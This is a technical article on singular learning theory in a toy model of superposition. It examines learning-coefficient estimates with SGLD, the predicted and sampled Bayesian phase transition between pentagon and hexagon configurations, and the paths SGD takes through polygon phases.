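The choice β = 1/log n comes from earlier work by Watanabe. At that value, the average of nLₙ over the draws agrees with the free energy in its leading terms, and λ is the coefficient of log n in the free energy. Lau and colleagues adapt this argument to a neighbourhood of one point, w*, and add a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² to keep the draws near it. They conjecture that the resulting coefficient equals λ under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved this or worked out the conditions.

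The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with noise added:

1. Start at w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch, scaled up to represent all n examples and multiplied by β, and take a small step downhill.
3. Add a small pull back towards w*, with strength γ.
4. Add random Gaussian noise whose variance equals the step size.
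5. Record the loss, and repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Each SGLD sample takes about as much compute as one training step. Standard samplers use the whole dataset at each step and reject some proposed moves to correct for the finite step size. SGLD does neither, so its estimates have no theoretical guarantee of being unbiased.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD, which uses small batches, with a standard method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. The test network had two hidden layers of twenty neurons, with ten inputs and ten outputs, and the number of examples ranged from 100 to 100,000. The two methods gave similar estimates, and SGLD was much faster, especially on the larger datasets. The agreement shows that using small batches had little effect on the estimates in this network, though both methods could still differ from the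 true λ in the same way.

The formula also indicates how local the sampling is at the pentagon. With n = 5,000, log n is 8.52 and nβ is 587, so if λ = 7, the average excess in Lₙ should be 7/587 = 0.012. This is 0.024 in the units of the population loss L, which omits the factor of one half. The hexagon's loss is only 0.021 below the pentagon's, so the sampler's excess loss is typically larger than the gap between the two. The sampling is therefore far from the limit of very small ε, in which λ has its exact meaning.

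### Estimates against theory

Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficient at all eighteen known families of critical points for six features. They used n = 5,000 and γ = 0.1, and ran ten independent chains of 10,000 steps from each point. The three families with a theoretical value allow a direct check:

| Critical point | Theory | Estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
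| 5-gon | 7 | 7.705 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.906 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.027 | 0.59 |

The estimates are too high by 10%, 17% and 6%. Each is within about one standard deviation of the theoretical value, but that standard deviation measures the spread of single chains, and each estimate is an average over several. If each average used six to ten chains, the errors are two to three and a half standard errors, so they are probably systematic. For the pentagon, one likely cause is that its flat region is limited in size. The unused column disturbs the vertices once its length passes about 0.3, and the noise in these runs is strong enough to move an unconstrained parameter about 0.7 from its starting point. The sampler would then repeatedly reach the edges of the flat region, where the extra loss would raise the estimate.

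For comparing phases, differences in the local learning coefficient matter more than the values themselves. From the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the coefficient rises by 1.5 in theory and 1.32 in the estimates, a reasonable match. From the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, it also rises by 1.5 in theory, but by 2.20 in the estimates. Chen and colleagues report that the estimates order the critical points as theory predicts. The 5-gon does have the lowest estimate of the three, but the estimates for the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon differ by 0.88, when in theory they should be equal.

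For the squares, the estimates are as follows, with the step size used for each group.

| Minuses | No plus | One plus | Two pluses | SGLD step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.30 | 5.76 | 6.20 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 2.99 | 3.39 | 4.10 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.0000005 |

Each plus raises the estimate by 0.48 on average, close to the 0.5 expected from the counting argument. In a square, the unused column already has to stay at zero, so a plus fixes only one more parameter, the bias. Each minus lowers the estimate, and by much more when it turns off the first vertex than the third.

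The step sizes differ because Chen and colleagues tuned them by hand. A chain that starts at a high-loss square can move to a different phase with lower loss. The average loss over the chain then falls below the loss at the starting point, which makes the bracket in the formula negative, and so λ̂ is negative too. They therefore discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point, and chose a step size for each group of three points so that most chains were kept. The pentagon and hexagon didn't need this tuning and got a step size of 0.00005, a hundred times the smallest one in the table.

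This tuning can make λ̂ too low. If nothing pulls a parameter back, the noise moves it by about the square root of the product of the step size and the number of steps. That is 0.7 for the pentagon and hexagon, 0.3 for the standard square, and 0.07 for the squares with four minuses. Near the standard square at n = 5,000, the distribution the chain should explore is roughly 0.09 wide for the length of a live column and 0.17 for an unused column. A chain with the smallest step size would stop before it had covered that range. Each chain starts at the critical point, where the excess loss is zero, so a chain that has not yet spread out underestimates λ̂.

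So the estimates for the high-loss squares are probably too low, and the bias grows with the loss of the point, because higher-loss points received smaller steps. The step sizes may partly explain why complexity falls as loss rises in the table. For example, the standard square's estimate of 5.30 is below the pentagon's 7.71, but counting directions gives 7.5 for the square and 7 for the pentagon. The standard square's estimate has a standard deviation across chains of only 0.04, against 1.53 for the square with one plus, but close agreement between chains doesn't rule out a bias that affects them all. The estimate of 0.00 for four minuses and no plus is exactly right, because the loss around that point is constant.

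The sampler cannot be hand-tuned for each critical point along a training run, because nobody knows in advance which one the network will approach. Chen and colleagues therefore used the same settings for all their training runs: a step size of 0.001, γ = 1, 500 steps and the full dataset. That step size is 20 times the one they used for the pentagon and 2,000 times their smallest. As a result, λ̂ is negative at some of the most degenerate squares. A true learning coefficient cannot be negative, so these values mean the sampler left the neighbourhood of its starting point. Chen and colleagues argue that the order of the values is still correct.

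### Tests on networks with a known coefficient

The toy model provides only three theoretical values for six features, too few to judge an estimator well. Deep linear networks provide many more. These networks multiply the input by a series of matrices with no ReLU in between, so they compute a single linear map, which many different sets of matrices can produce. Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with her formula on networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. The agreement held when they started the sampler from a minimum that SGD had found, as one must in practice, instead of from a true minimum of the population loss. This removed a concern about using the same data both to find the point and to measure the loss around it.

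Lau and colleagues also applied the estimator to a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower λ̂ and better test accuracy. No theoretical value exists for such a network, so they compare runs that differ in one setting at a time.

*From Global to Local* (2025) used deep linear networks as a benchmark for comparing samplers. It tested networks of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters at specially constructed points where the exact λ is easy to obtain. For more typical points the benchmark stops at about 10,000 parameters, because computing the exact λ there requires solving integer optimisation problems that become infeasible for larger networks. The most accurate samplers were RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size to each parameter. This matters for the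 toy model, where one step size has to serve directions of very different steepness and Chen and colleagues had to reset it by hand from one group of points to the next. Samplers that do well on linear networks may still be inaccurate on the toy model, however, because linear networks have neither dead features nor the kink that the ReLU introduces at the square.

In a smaller test, Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated the local learning coefficient λ of networks that multiply a 100-dimensional input by two matrices, with a bottleneck of r dimensions between them. Matrices of rank r form a smooth surface of dimension r(200 − r), so λ should be half of that, which is 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimates for 20 values of r had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². This is the right shape, but the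 curve's coefficients are about 13% to 14% too small. The estimator therefore gave values that were too low in this test, whereas its values at the pentagon and hexagon were too high.

Lakkapragada also tried polynomials in one variable, with degrees up to about 1,000. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. A plausible reason is that high powers of a number between −1 and 1 are nearly zero for most inputs, so the loss hardly responds to their coefficients. Each fit also used only 500 data points, so from degree 500 upwards the polynomial has more coefficients than the data can determine, and the training loss is exactly flat in some directions. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to different coefficients giving the same function on the restricted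 inputs, which cannot be right because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

A sampler with limited data and steps cannot distinguish a nearly flat direction from a flat one. The estimate therefore reflects the volume of good parameters at the scale the sampler explores, and it equals λ only if the volume's scaling exponent has already reached its limiting value at that scale.

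## At what sample size does the Bayesian posterior jump, and does sampling confirm it?

The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon but a higher learning coefficient, so the posterior should concentrate on the pentagon at small sample sizes and on the hexagon at large ones. Chen and colleagues used a formula from SLT to predict that the swap occurs at about 601 examples, then sampled from the posterior and found it between 600 and 700. The sampling confirms the swap and its direction. The close match between the numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction leaves out a factor of ½ and several constants, which would shift it in opposite directions.

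### The local free energy

The unnormalised weight of a region is the integral of φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) over that region. The local free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest F has the most weight. Lowering F by 1 multiplies the weight by e, about 2.7.

The volume law for parameters near a minimum turns this integral into a formula:

1. Replace Lₙ, the loss on the n examples, with its average L over the true distribution.
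2. Call the lowest loss in the region L\*, and write t for the amount by which a parameter's loss exceeds it. For small t, the prior probability of parameters with an excess below t is about A · t^λ, where A is a constant.
3. The thin layer of parameters with an excess between t and t + dt then has prior probability A · λ · t^(λ−1) · dt. Every parameter in the layer has the same likelihood factor, exp(−nL\*) · exp(−nt).
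4. Adding up the layers gives exp(−nL\*) · A · Γ(λ+1) · n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL\* + λ log n + C, with C = −log(A · Γ(λ+1)).

We can check the formula on the valley u² over the square from −1 to 1. Its volume is 4√ε, so A = 4 and λ = 1/2, and the formula gives an integral of 4 · Γ(3/2)/√n = 3.545/√n. Integrating exp(−nu²) directly over the square gives the same value, 2√(π/n).

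The first term of F penalises a bad fit and grows in proportion to n. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly, since doubling the data adds only 0.69λ to it. If the volume law contains a logarithm (m greater than 1), F has another term, −(m − 1) log log n, which Chen and colleagues include in the constant term.

Watanabe proved the formula for a whole model, and applying it to one region at a time requires further assumptions. The regions must together cover the parameter space, and each must contain in its interior the point that minimises the loss within it. The loss must be analytic, which it is not at the squares. Each region must also satisfy relative finite variance, a condition that limits how much a parameter's fit can vary between datasets, relative to how much worse it fits on average than the best parameter. The sample size n must also be large, but the theorem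 gives no threshold.

The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects to that last assumption. It accepts that the formula becomes exact as n grows with the network held fixed, but argues that neural networks have so many parameters that the error at a realistic n could be enormous. The toy model is an easy case because it has only 18 parameters. Even so, Chen and colleagues treat the formula's validity at a few hundred examples as an experimental question.

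### How the posterior selects a phase

The total weight of the posterior is the sum of exp(−F) over all regions, and the region with the smallest F usually accounts for nearly all of it. This effect is called internal model selection because it resembles selecting among several smaller models, one for each region, within a single model.

Take two phases α and β, and write ΔL, Δλ and ΔC for the value at β minus the value at α. Their free energies are equal when

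n ΔL + Δλ log n + ΔC = 0.

The solution n is the critical sample size. If β has a lower loss and a higher coefficient, the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the other two, so β overtakes α. If all three terms favor β, the equation has no solution above n = 1 and α never comes first.

A commenter under *Announcing Timaeus*, a post launching a research group, calls this a first-order transition in the statistical physics sense, like water boiling. Both phases exist on either side of the critical point, and only their relative weights change as data accumulates, without the pentagon deforming into the hexagon.

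A swap between two phases is global if it happens at the top of the ranking and local if a third phase ranks above both. For example, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the pentagon in a local swap. By the formula, this happens only at about n = 1,600, when the hexagon already outweighs both.

There is a shortcut for telling which phases can ever reach the top. Without the constants, the equation becomes

n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL.

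The right-hand side is the complexity added per unit of loss removed. The left-hand side increases with n when n > e. So if the posterior moves from α to β and later from β to γ, the second step must add more complexity per unit of loss removed than the first. On a plot of loss against λ, the line joining successive phases must therefore slope down less steeply at each step.

The ratio of the increase in learning coefficient to the decrease in loss is about 40 from the square to the pentagon, using the sampling estimate of 5.30 for the square's coefficient, and 73 from the pentagon to the hexagon. This ratio must rise at each step for the posterior to visit the polygons in turn, so the order square, pentagon, hexagon is possible. The posterior skips the 5⁺-gon and goes directly from the pentagon to the hexagon, because the ratio is 216 from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon but 0 from there to the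 hexagon.

However, the square's place in this sequence depends on an uncertain coefficient. Counting directions by volume gave 7.5 for the square, above the pentagon's 7. If that is right, the pentagon has both lower loss and lower complexity than the square, and only the constants could favor the square at very small n.

### The pentagon and the hexagon

Chen and colleagues calculate the constants C from the prior alone. The standard normal prior has density proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2), so it contributes ‖w‖²/2 to C. The pentagon has five columns of squared length 1.370 and five biases of −0.2823, which gives 3.624 if its unused column and bias are near zero. The hexagon has six longer columns and six biases of larger magnitude, which give 6.378. The prior density is therefore e^2.75, or about 16, times higher at the pentagon than at the hexagon.

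The three differences, hexagon minus pentagon, are

- ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055
- Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5
- ΔC = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535

The curves cross at n = 601, where the hexagon's advantage in loss is 601 × 0.02055 = 12.35. Its disadvantage is also 12.35, with 1.5 × log 601 = 9.60 from complexity and 2.75 from the prior.

The swap is gradual on the scale of individual examples. By the same formula, the odds between the two phases are as follows.

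| n | Free energy of hexagon minus pentagon | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.14 | pentagon 171 to 1 |
| 400 | 3.52 | pentagon 34 to 1 |
| 500 | 1.80 | pentagon 6 to 1 |
| 601 | 0 | equal |
| 700 | −1.81 | hexagon 6 to 1 |
| 800 | −3.66 | hexagon 39 to 1 |
| 1,000 | −7.43 | hexagon 1,700 to 1 |

The posterior odds shift from 10 to 1 in favor of one phase to 10 to 1 in favor of the other between about n = 470 and n = 730. A sampling experiment on a grid of sample sizes should show a crossover a few hundred examples wide.

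The critical sample size is sensitive to its inputs. Setting the prior term ΔC to zero lowers it from 601 to about 445. Keeping ΔC but using the sampled coefficients (9.027 and 7.705) instead of the theoretical ones gives about 540. Changing ΔC by 1 moves the crossing by about 55 examples, because near n = 600 each extra example changes the free energy difference by only 0.018. Chen and colleagues say that the critical size depends mainly on the ratio of Δλ to ΔL, but that the constants can matter a good deal.

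### Sampling the posterior

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew parameters from the posterior at a range of sample sizes. They used the No-U-Turn sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its probability. The sampler moves like a ball rolling over the negative log posterior and ends each roll when the path starts to double back. Unlike the Langevin sampler used to estimate the learning coefficient, it has no term pulling it back to a starting point, so it can in principle visit every phase.

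For each sample size they:

1. generated n examples from the true distribution,
2. started six chains at random parameters,
3. ran each for 5,000 steps after discarding the first 500,
4. kept every tenth step, which left 3,000 parameters in all, and
5. repeated the procedure with ten different random seeds, each giving a new dataset.

They then sorted every sampled parameter into a phase by counting its positive biases and the columns of W at the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all six arrows' tips. A sample with five corners and no positive bias counts as a pentagon, and one with five corners and one positive bias counts as a 5⁺-gon. The pentagon's unused column doesn't change the number of corners, because a short column lies inside the hull whichever way it points.

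In the averages over the ten datasets, the hexagon overtakes the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. The 5⁺-gon appears both before and after this change, but with a much lower share. This fits the formula, which gives it about 1/230 of the pentagon's weight at n = 600.

The sorting rule uses only the outline of a configuration, and six arrows can have five corners without resembling a regular pentagon. The formula applies only if the samples in a region cluster around its critical point. To check this, Chen and colleagues used t-SNE, which draws many-dimensional points on a plane so that similar points land close together. They measured the similarity of two parameters after aligning their rotations and column orders, with a penalty for biases of different sign, and then looked at samples from each cluster at n = 500, 700 and 1,000. The large clusters were made up of true pentagons and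 hexagons with biases near the calculated values. Some pentagons had a visible sixth column with a large negative bias, as the theory allows.

Below n = 400 the results are hard to interpret. The posterior is so spread out that many samples lie far from any critical point, often near the border between two regions. Squares with silent vertices, which the sorting rule does not separate out, also begin to take a noticeable share, and unclassified critical points may too. Chen and colleagues' theoretical curves are also hard to interpret in this range, because the curves for the squares depend on estimated coefficients. A resemblance between the two plots at n = 200 would therefore mean little, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on it.

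The sampler fails at large n because each phase becomes a narrow, deep basin that chains rarely leave. In a run at n = 4,000, most of the six chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase and seldom left it, and only one of those reached the hexagon. The measured share of hexagons depended mainly on how many chains had started there, even though by the formula the hexagon should have more than e^50 times the weight of the 5⁺-gon at that size.

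Chen and colleagues checked for stuck chains across the reported range by plotting the loss and phase of every sample in the order the chains produced them. A stuck chain would show a narrow band of loss, or only one phase where other chains show several. They found neither sign. At n = 1,000, every chain visited lesser phases as well as the hexagon.

### Four and five features

In the same experiment with four features, the square, which has zero loss here, dominated at every sample size tested. Chen and colleagues say this follows from the theory because no triangle has zero loss, but that argument covers only large n. A simpler phase could still win when data is scarce, so the evidence for the square's dominance at small n comes from the experiment.

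With five features, the posterior moves from the square to the pentagon as n grows, both in the theoretical curves and in the samples. The square's loss is 0.06667 and the pentagon's is 0.01583, a gap 2.5 times the one between the pentagon and hexagon with six features. The predicted critical size is very uncertain because Chen and colleagues list four possible coefficients for the square, from 4 to 5.5. With the prior constants included, these put the crossing between about 190 and 380. A volume count like the one that gave 7.5 for six features gives a coefficient of 6.5 here, which puts the crossing at about 75. So the experiment supports the order of the phases but cannot test the predicted sample size for the switch.

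The five-feature case offers a cleaner test of the slope condition. The 4⁺-gon has a lower loss than the standard square (0.05667), but it should never dominate between the square and the pentagon. This is because the step from the square to the 4⁺-gon adds 100 units of complexity per unit of loss removed, while the step from there to the pentagon adds at most 49. The 4⁺-gon never dominated in the samples either.

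Chen and colleagues adjusted the sorting rule for these smaller models because a standard square has biases of exactly zero. The smallest disturbance makes some of them positive, so a count of positive biases is meaningless. With four features, they counted only corners. With five, they classified a square as a 4⁺-gon only if the column with the positive bias was shorter than 0.5.

### The missing factor of ½

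The likelihood that Chen and colleagues print, and say that they sampled with, has half the population loss L in its exponent. Their calculation of the critical size uses the whole of L. With the half put back, the equation for the pentagon and hexagon becomes

n × 0.010275 = 1.5 log n + 2.7535,

and its solution is about 1,316, more than twice the published prediction. At n = 1,000 the pentagon would still have 17 times the hexagon's weight, whereas the samples at that size are mostly hexagons.

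So either the sampler used a likelihood without the half, or the constants are wrong. The constants are certainly incomplete. Chen and colleagues say that these terms are not well understood and assume that the prior provides the largest part. A better estimate is possible for the pentagon and the hexagon because both are minimally singular. Near each, the posterior is approximately Gaussian in the directions where the loss rises, and its integral along a direction where the loss has curvature a is √(2π/(na)).

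The following table lists what each factor adds to the free energy difference, hexagon minus pentagon. A negative number favours the hexagon.

| Source of the constant | Without the ½ | With the ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Prior density at the polygon | +2.75 | +2.75 |
| The 2π in the Gaussian integrals | −2.76 | −2.76 |
| Curvature of the loss | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Room for the pentagon's unused column | about 0 | about 0 |
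| Number and length of the circles of equivalent polygons | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Total | −3.3 | −4.3 |
| Resulting critical size | about 240 | about 480 |

The 2π term comes from the three extra directions that the hexagon constrains. It is 1.5 × log 2π = 2.76, and it cancels the prior term almost exactly. Adding only this term would return the prediction to about 445 without the half, or bring it to about 1,010 with the half.

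The curvature term is the largest. The expression 1.5 log n penalizes the hexagon for its three extra constraints as though the loss had a curvature of 1 in each of them. The real curvature is much smaller because the loss is an average over six features and any one weight affects only some of the inputs. Comparing the second derivatives at the two polygons gives about 0.12 per extra direction, or half that if the likelihood includes the ½. The constraints are therefore looser than log n alone suggests, and the hexagon's penalty is smaller.

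The remaining rows are close to zero. At a few hundred examples, the pentagon's unused column and bias can move through a region whose prior-weighted volume is close to 1, so its logarithm is close to zero. Six labelled features can form a pentagon with one left out in 144 ways and a hexagon in 120, but the hexagon's longer circles offset this small advantage for the pentagon.

These figures use L, the average loss over the true distribution, but the posterior depends on the loss on the actual examples. The difference matters more for the pentagon, which can leave out any one of the six features. In a dataset of 600 examples, each feature appears about 100 times, give or take 9, and the posterior favours the pentagon that leaves out the feature with the fewest and smallest examples. The hexagon stores all six features, so it does not have this advantage. By a rough estimate, this delays the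 switch by 100 to 200 examples, to around 600 with the half and around 400 without.

The estimate with the half is near the observed range of 600 to 700, but neither estimate is precise, because the Gaussian approximation is poor at these sample sizes. With the half and n = 480, a hexagon's bias would typically differ by about 0.26 from its best value of −0.618. The overlap between neighbouring columns exceeds the size of the bias by only 0.25, so a downward shift of that size removes the interference, after which the loss no longer has the shape the calculation assumes. Errors of 1 or more in the free energy are quite possible, and with the half, each unit of error moves the crossing by more than 100 examples.

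The agreement between 601 and the observed range therefore looks partly accidental. Leaving out the half makes the predicted critical size too small, and leaving out the curvature makes it too large, by a similar amount, so the two errors roughly cancel. The formula's broader predictions hold up better: the pentagon dominates the posterior at smaller sample sizes, the hexagon dominates at larger ones, and the switch comes at hundreds of examples.

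The 5⁺-gon gives a separate hint about which likelihood the sampler used. It has the same coefficient on log n as the hexagon, so that term cancels in their ratio, and the omitted constants change the ratio by the same factor with or without the half. At n = 1,000, using only the prior constants, the 5⁺-gon should have about 1/52,000 of the hexagon's weight without the half and about 1/58 with it. Without the half, we would expect no 5⁺-gons in 3,000 samples, but Chen and colleagues found a small number at that n. This favours the printed likelihood, which includes the half. However, a chain that started in the 5⁺-gon phase and was slow to leave it, as happened at n = 4,000, would produce the same result.

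The paper does not settle the question, because its text describes one likelihood and its prediction uses another. The website of co-author Susan Wei links to the paper's code, which would show which likelihood the sampler used.

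## What path does SGD take through the same configurations?

SGD moves through the polygons in the direction that SLT suggests, towards lower loss and a higher estimated learning coefficient λ̂, but it stops earlier than the posterior does. With 1,000 examples, most posterior samples are hexagons, but Chen and colleagues never saw a network trained on that many examples go from a pentagon to a hexagon. One reason, from the loss formula, is that the pentagon's unused feature usually receives no gradient, so training cannot add it.

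### Two ways of starting

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues started SGD at a 4-gon and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained for 4,500 epochs (passes through the dataset), or 225,000 steps, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. During training, they recorded the loss on the training set, the loss on 5,000 test examples and the loss from the formula.

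They also estimated λ̂ every 30 epochs, or 150 times per run. Each estimate used 500 passes through the dataset, so measuring λ̂ took about 17 times as much computation as training. They smoothed the curve over six estimates, which can spread a sudden jump over 180 epochs.

Chen and colleagues chose this 4-gon start so that SGD would soon meet critical points with high loss, where transitions are easier to observe. The standard square has a loss of 0.111, but several runs first settled at losses between 0.15 and 0.27, so some must have started from squares with silent vertices. They do not say which ones they used. Because this choice biases the experiment towards squares, it can show how SGD leaves a square but not whether a network with ordinary random weights would ever reach one.

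The second experiment had 400 runs of 5,000 epochs, again with 1,000 training examples. Each run started at a random sample from the posterior at n = 100. Chen and colleagues give no reason for this choice, but it makes a harder test of whether the polygons affect training, because that posterior is broad and many starting points are far from any critical point. The loss curves still flattened mainly at the levels calculated for the known polygons, so these critical points slow SGD down from a wide range of starts.

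Starting from a posterior based on so few examples biases the beginning of each run towards simple solutions with high loss. The low complexity there comes from the posterior, not from SGD, so only the later part of each run shows what SGD does.

### One run from square to pentagon

In Chen and colleagues' main example run, SGD goes from the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to the 4⁺-gon and then to the 5-gon. At each plateau, the network stores some of the six features as columns, always outputs the average value for others (the pluses), and always outputs zero for the rest, which are dead.

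The 4⁺⁺⁻-gon stores three features, guesses two and has one dead feature. Its three working columns form a T, and its loss is 0.153. In the first transition, a guessed feature grows a column in the empty corner of the square. The network then stores four features and guesses one, with one still dead, and the loss drops to 0.104.

The formula shows why SGD leaves the first plateau. Suppose the silent vertex's column is close to zero, and a guessed feature grows a column of small length l towards the empty corner. The TMS potential H then changes by about −0.25l − 0.75l². The linear term arises because the three working columns do not sum to zero. It makes the loss slope gently downhill from the start, so SGD needs no noise to move.

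The second transition turns the square into a pentagon. The last guessed feature grows a column between two existing ones, which move apart to make room, and the loss falls to 0.069. This step is harder because the square has no empty corner left, and a new column of length l adds about 1.25l² to H if nothing else changes. If the neighbouring columns and biases adjust as the new column grows, a rough calculation along one path shows H rising by about 0.03 before it starts to fall. That is a rise of less than 0.002 in the loss. A sample of 1,000 examples shifts the loss by about this much, and SGD adds more noise, so a run can plausibly get past the rise.

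The estimated learning coefficient λ̂ rises as the loss falls. With the sampler tuned separately for each point, λ̂ is 4.10 at the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, 5.76 at the 4⁺-gon and 7.71 at the pentagon. Chen and colleagues also saw λ̂ jump at each transition during the run, using a single sampler setting throughout. They call the loss and λ̂ curves "opposing staircases".

The exact coefficient λ may fall at the second step, even though the estimate λ̂ rises by almost 2. Counting directions by volume gives 7.5 for the standard square, and fixing the guessed feature's bias adds 0.5, so the 4⁺-gon has a coefficient of 8. The pentagon's coefficient is 7, so λ falls by 1 if the volume count is right.

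### Every transition observed

Chen and colleagues plot every run that had a transition among the 30 random seeds in the first experiment. There are seven besides the main example, which may or may not be one of the 30, so about a quarter of the runs changed configuration. The eight plotted runs are as follows.

| Path | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 | 1 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 3 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 1 |
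| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 1 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 |

The paper's full list has one more transition, from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which does not occur in any of these eight runs. The next table gives the loss, the separately tuned λ̂ and the number of features in each group for all eight transitions.

| Transition | Loss | λ̂ | Stored | Guessed | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.62 → 1.69 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
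| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.90 → 2.10 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.10 → 2.99 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.60 → 3.39 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.39 → 5.30 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.10 → 5.76 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.76 → 7.71 | 4 → 5 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
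| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.71 → 9.91 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

The groups show a pattern that Chen and colleagues do not point out. In each of the first seven transitions, exactly one guessed feature becomes a stored one, and the number of dead features stays the same. All eight plotted runs end when no guessed features are left. A run's final configuration therefore depends on how many dead features it has when it reaches its first plateau. A run with one dead feature can reach the pentagon, and a run with three can store only three features. A run would need no dead features to reach the hexagon.

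This may also be why most of the 30 seeds showed no transition. A run that starts with no guessed features has none to convert, and its dead features cannot take part in a transition.

The transitions between squares also all reduce the loss by the same amount, 0.0486. A guessed feature adds 0.875 to H and a perfectly stored one adds nothing, so going from guessing a feature to storing it perfectly lowers the loss by 0.875/18, or 0.0486. The step from the square to the pentagon lowers it by only 0.035 because the columns of a pentagon interfere with each other.

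### How much the rise in λ̂ means

SGD lowers the loss on average, so we would expect the loss to fall in any run that leaves a plateau. The rise in λ̂ is more informative, and it occurs in all eight transitions listed.

Its strength varies widely, though. From the 4⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁻⁻-gon, λ̂ rises by 0.07, while the standard deviation across sampling chains is almost 0.9 at both points. From the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁺⁻⁻-gon, it rises by 0.20, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 1.00, so both rises are indistinguishable from zero. The other six rises range from 0.8 to 2.2, and the largest are at the square with lower loss and at the pentagon.

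Part of the rise also comes from the estimator, which underestimates λ̂ at high-loss squares, especially with the single sampler setting used during training. This bias does not account for the whole rise, because λ̂ also increases between the pentagon and the 5⁺-gon, where the sampler settings were the same.

### Why no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon

Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition from the pentagon to the hexagon may happen during training, but with a low probability at each step. The argument below derives a stronger answer for most pentagons from the loss formula, which is not a result they report.

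A pentagon's dead feature gets no gradient from any example while the other columns stay fixed, so SGD noise cannot move its column or bias. Noise still moves the other five columns, which might in principle revive the feature. But if the dead feature's column has length zero, its overlap with the others stays zero however they move, so they cannot revive it.

SGD can then never reach the hexagon unless a disturbance pushes one of the other biases above zero. The same is true of a short sixth column if its bias is negative enough to cancel every overlap.

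Runs that pass through a square are likely to end up in this state. In a square, an unused column of any length adds to the loss, so training shrinks it towards zero. By the time the pentagon forms, the dead feature has a column of almost zero length and a bias stuck at whatever negative value it had.

The reported transition from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon tests this argument, because the dead bias must rise from a negative value to 1/12. The argument rules that out for a fully dead feature, so either the feature was not fully dead in those runs or the argument is incomplete.

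Feature 6 can look dead while its output still fires. If its column has length l, its own input gives the output a signal of up to l², so the output fires if the bias is above −l². For a column of length 0.2, that limit is −0.04. If the bias is above the limit and not too close to it, the gradient pulls the bias up, and once positive it settles at 1/12. The column shrinks to zero, and the result is a 5⁺-gon.

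One weakness of this explanation is that a run that left the pentagon this way would hardly have a plateau there. Once the bias starts to rise, it approaches 1/12 with a time constant of about 100 steps, or two epochs, at the paper's learning rate. The transition probably comes from the second experiment, where a posterior sample can start with a long sixth column. Chen and colleagues do not show an individual run of this kind, so we cannot check the size of the bias before the jump.

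Reaching the 5⁺-gon would not make the hexagon easy to reach either. At the 5⁺-gon, output 6 fires on every input, so SGD noise does act on the sixth column. But that column has to grow to a length of 1.32 to form the hexagon, and growing it to only 0.4 raises H by about 0.1, even if its bias adjusts to the best value at each length. This raises the loss by about 0.006, at least three times the rise between the 4⁺-gon and the pentagon. SGD has to make this climb by chance, which fits the low probability that Chen and colleagues propose.

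The posterior sampler has neither problem at moderate n. It adds random motion in every direction, including directions where the loss is flat, so the dead bias and column wander until the sampler can reach the hexagon.

### Random starts

The argument about dead features also applies to ordinary random starts. If every weight and bias starts as a random number with a standard deviation of 0.01, equally likely to be positive or negative, a column's squared length is about 0.0002, far smaller than a typical bias. A feature that starts with a negative bias should therefore produce no output and get no gradient, while a feature with a positive bias should start to learn.

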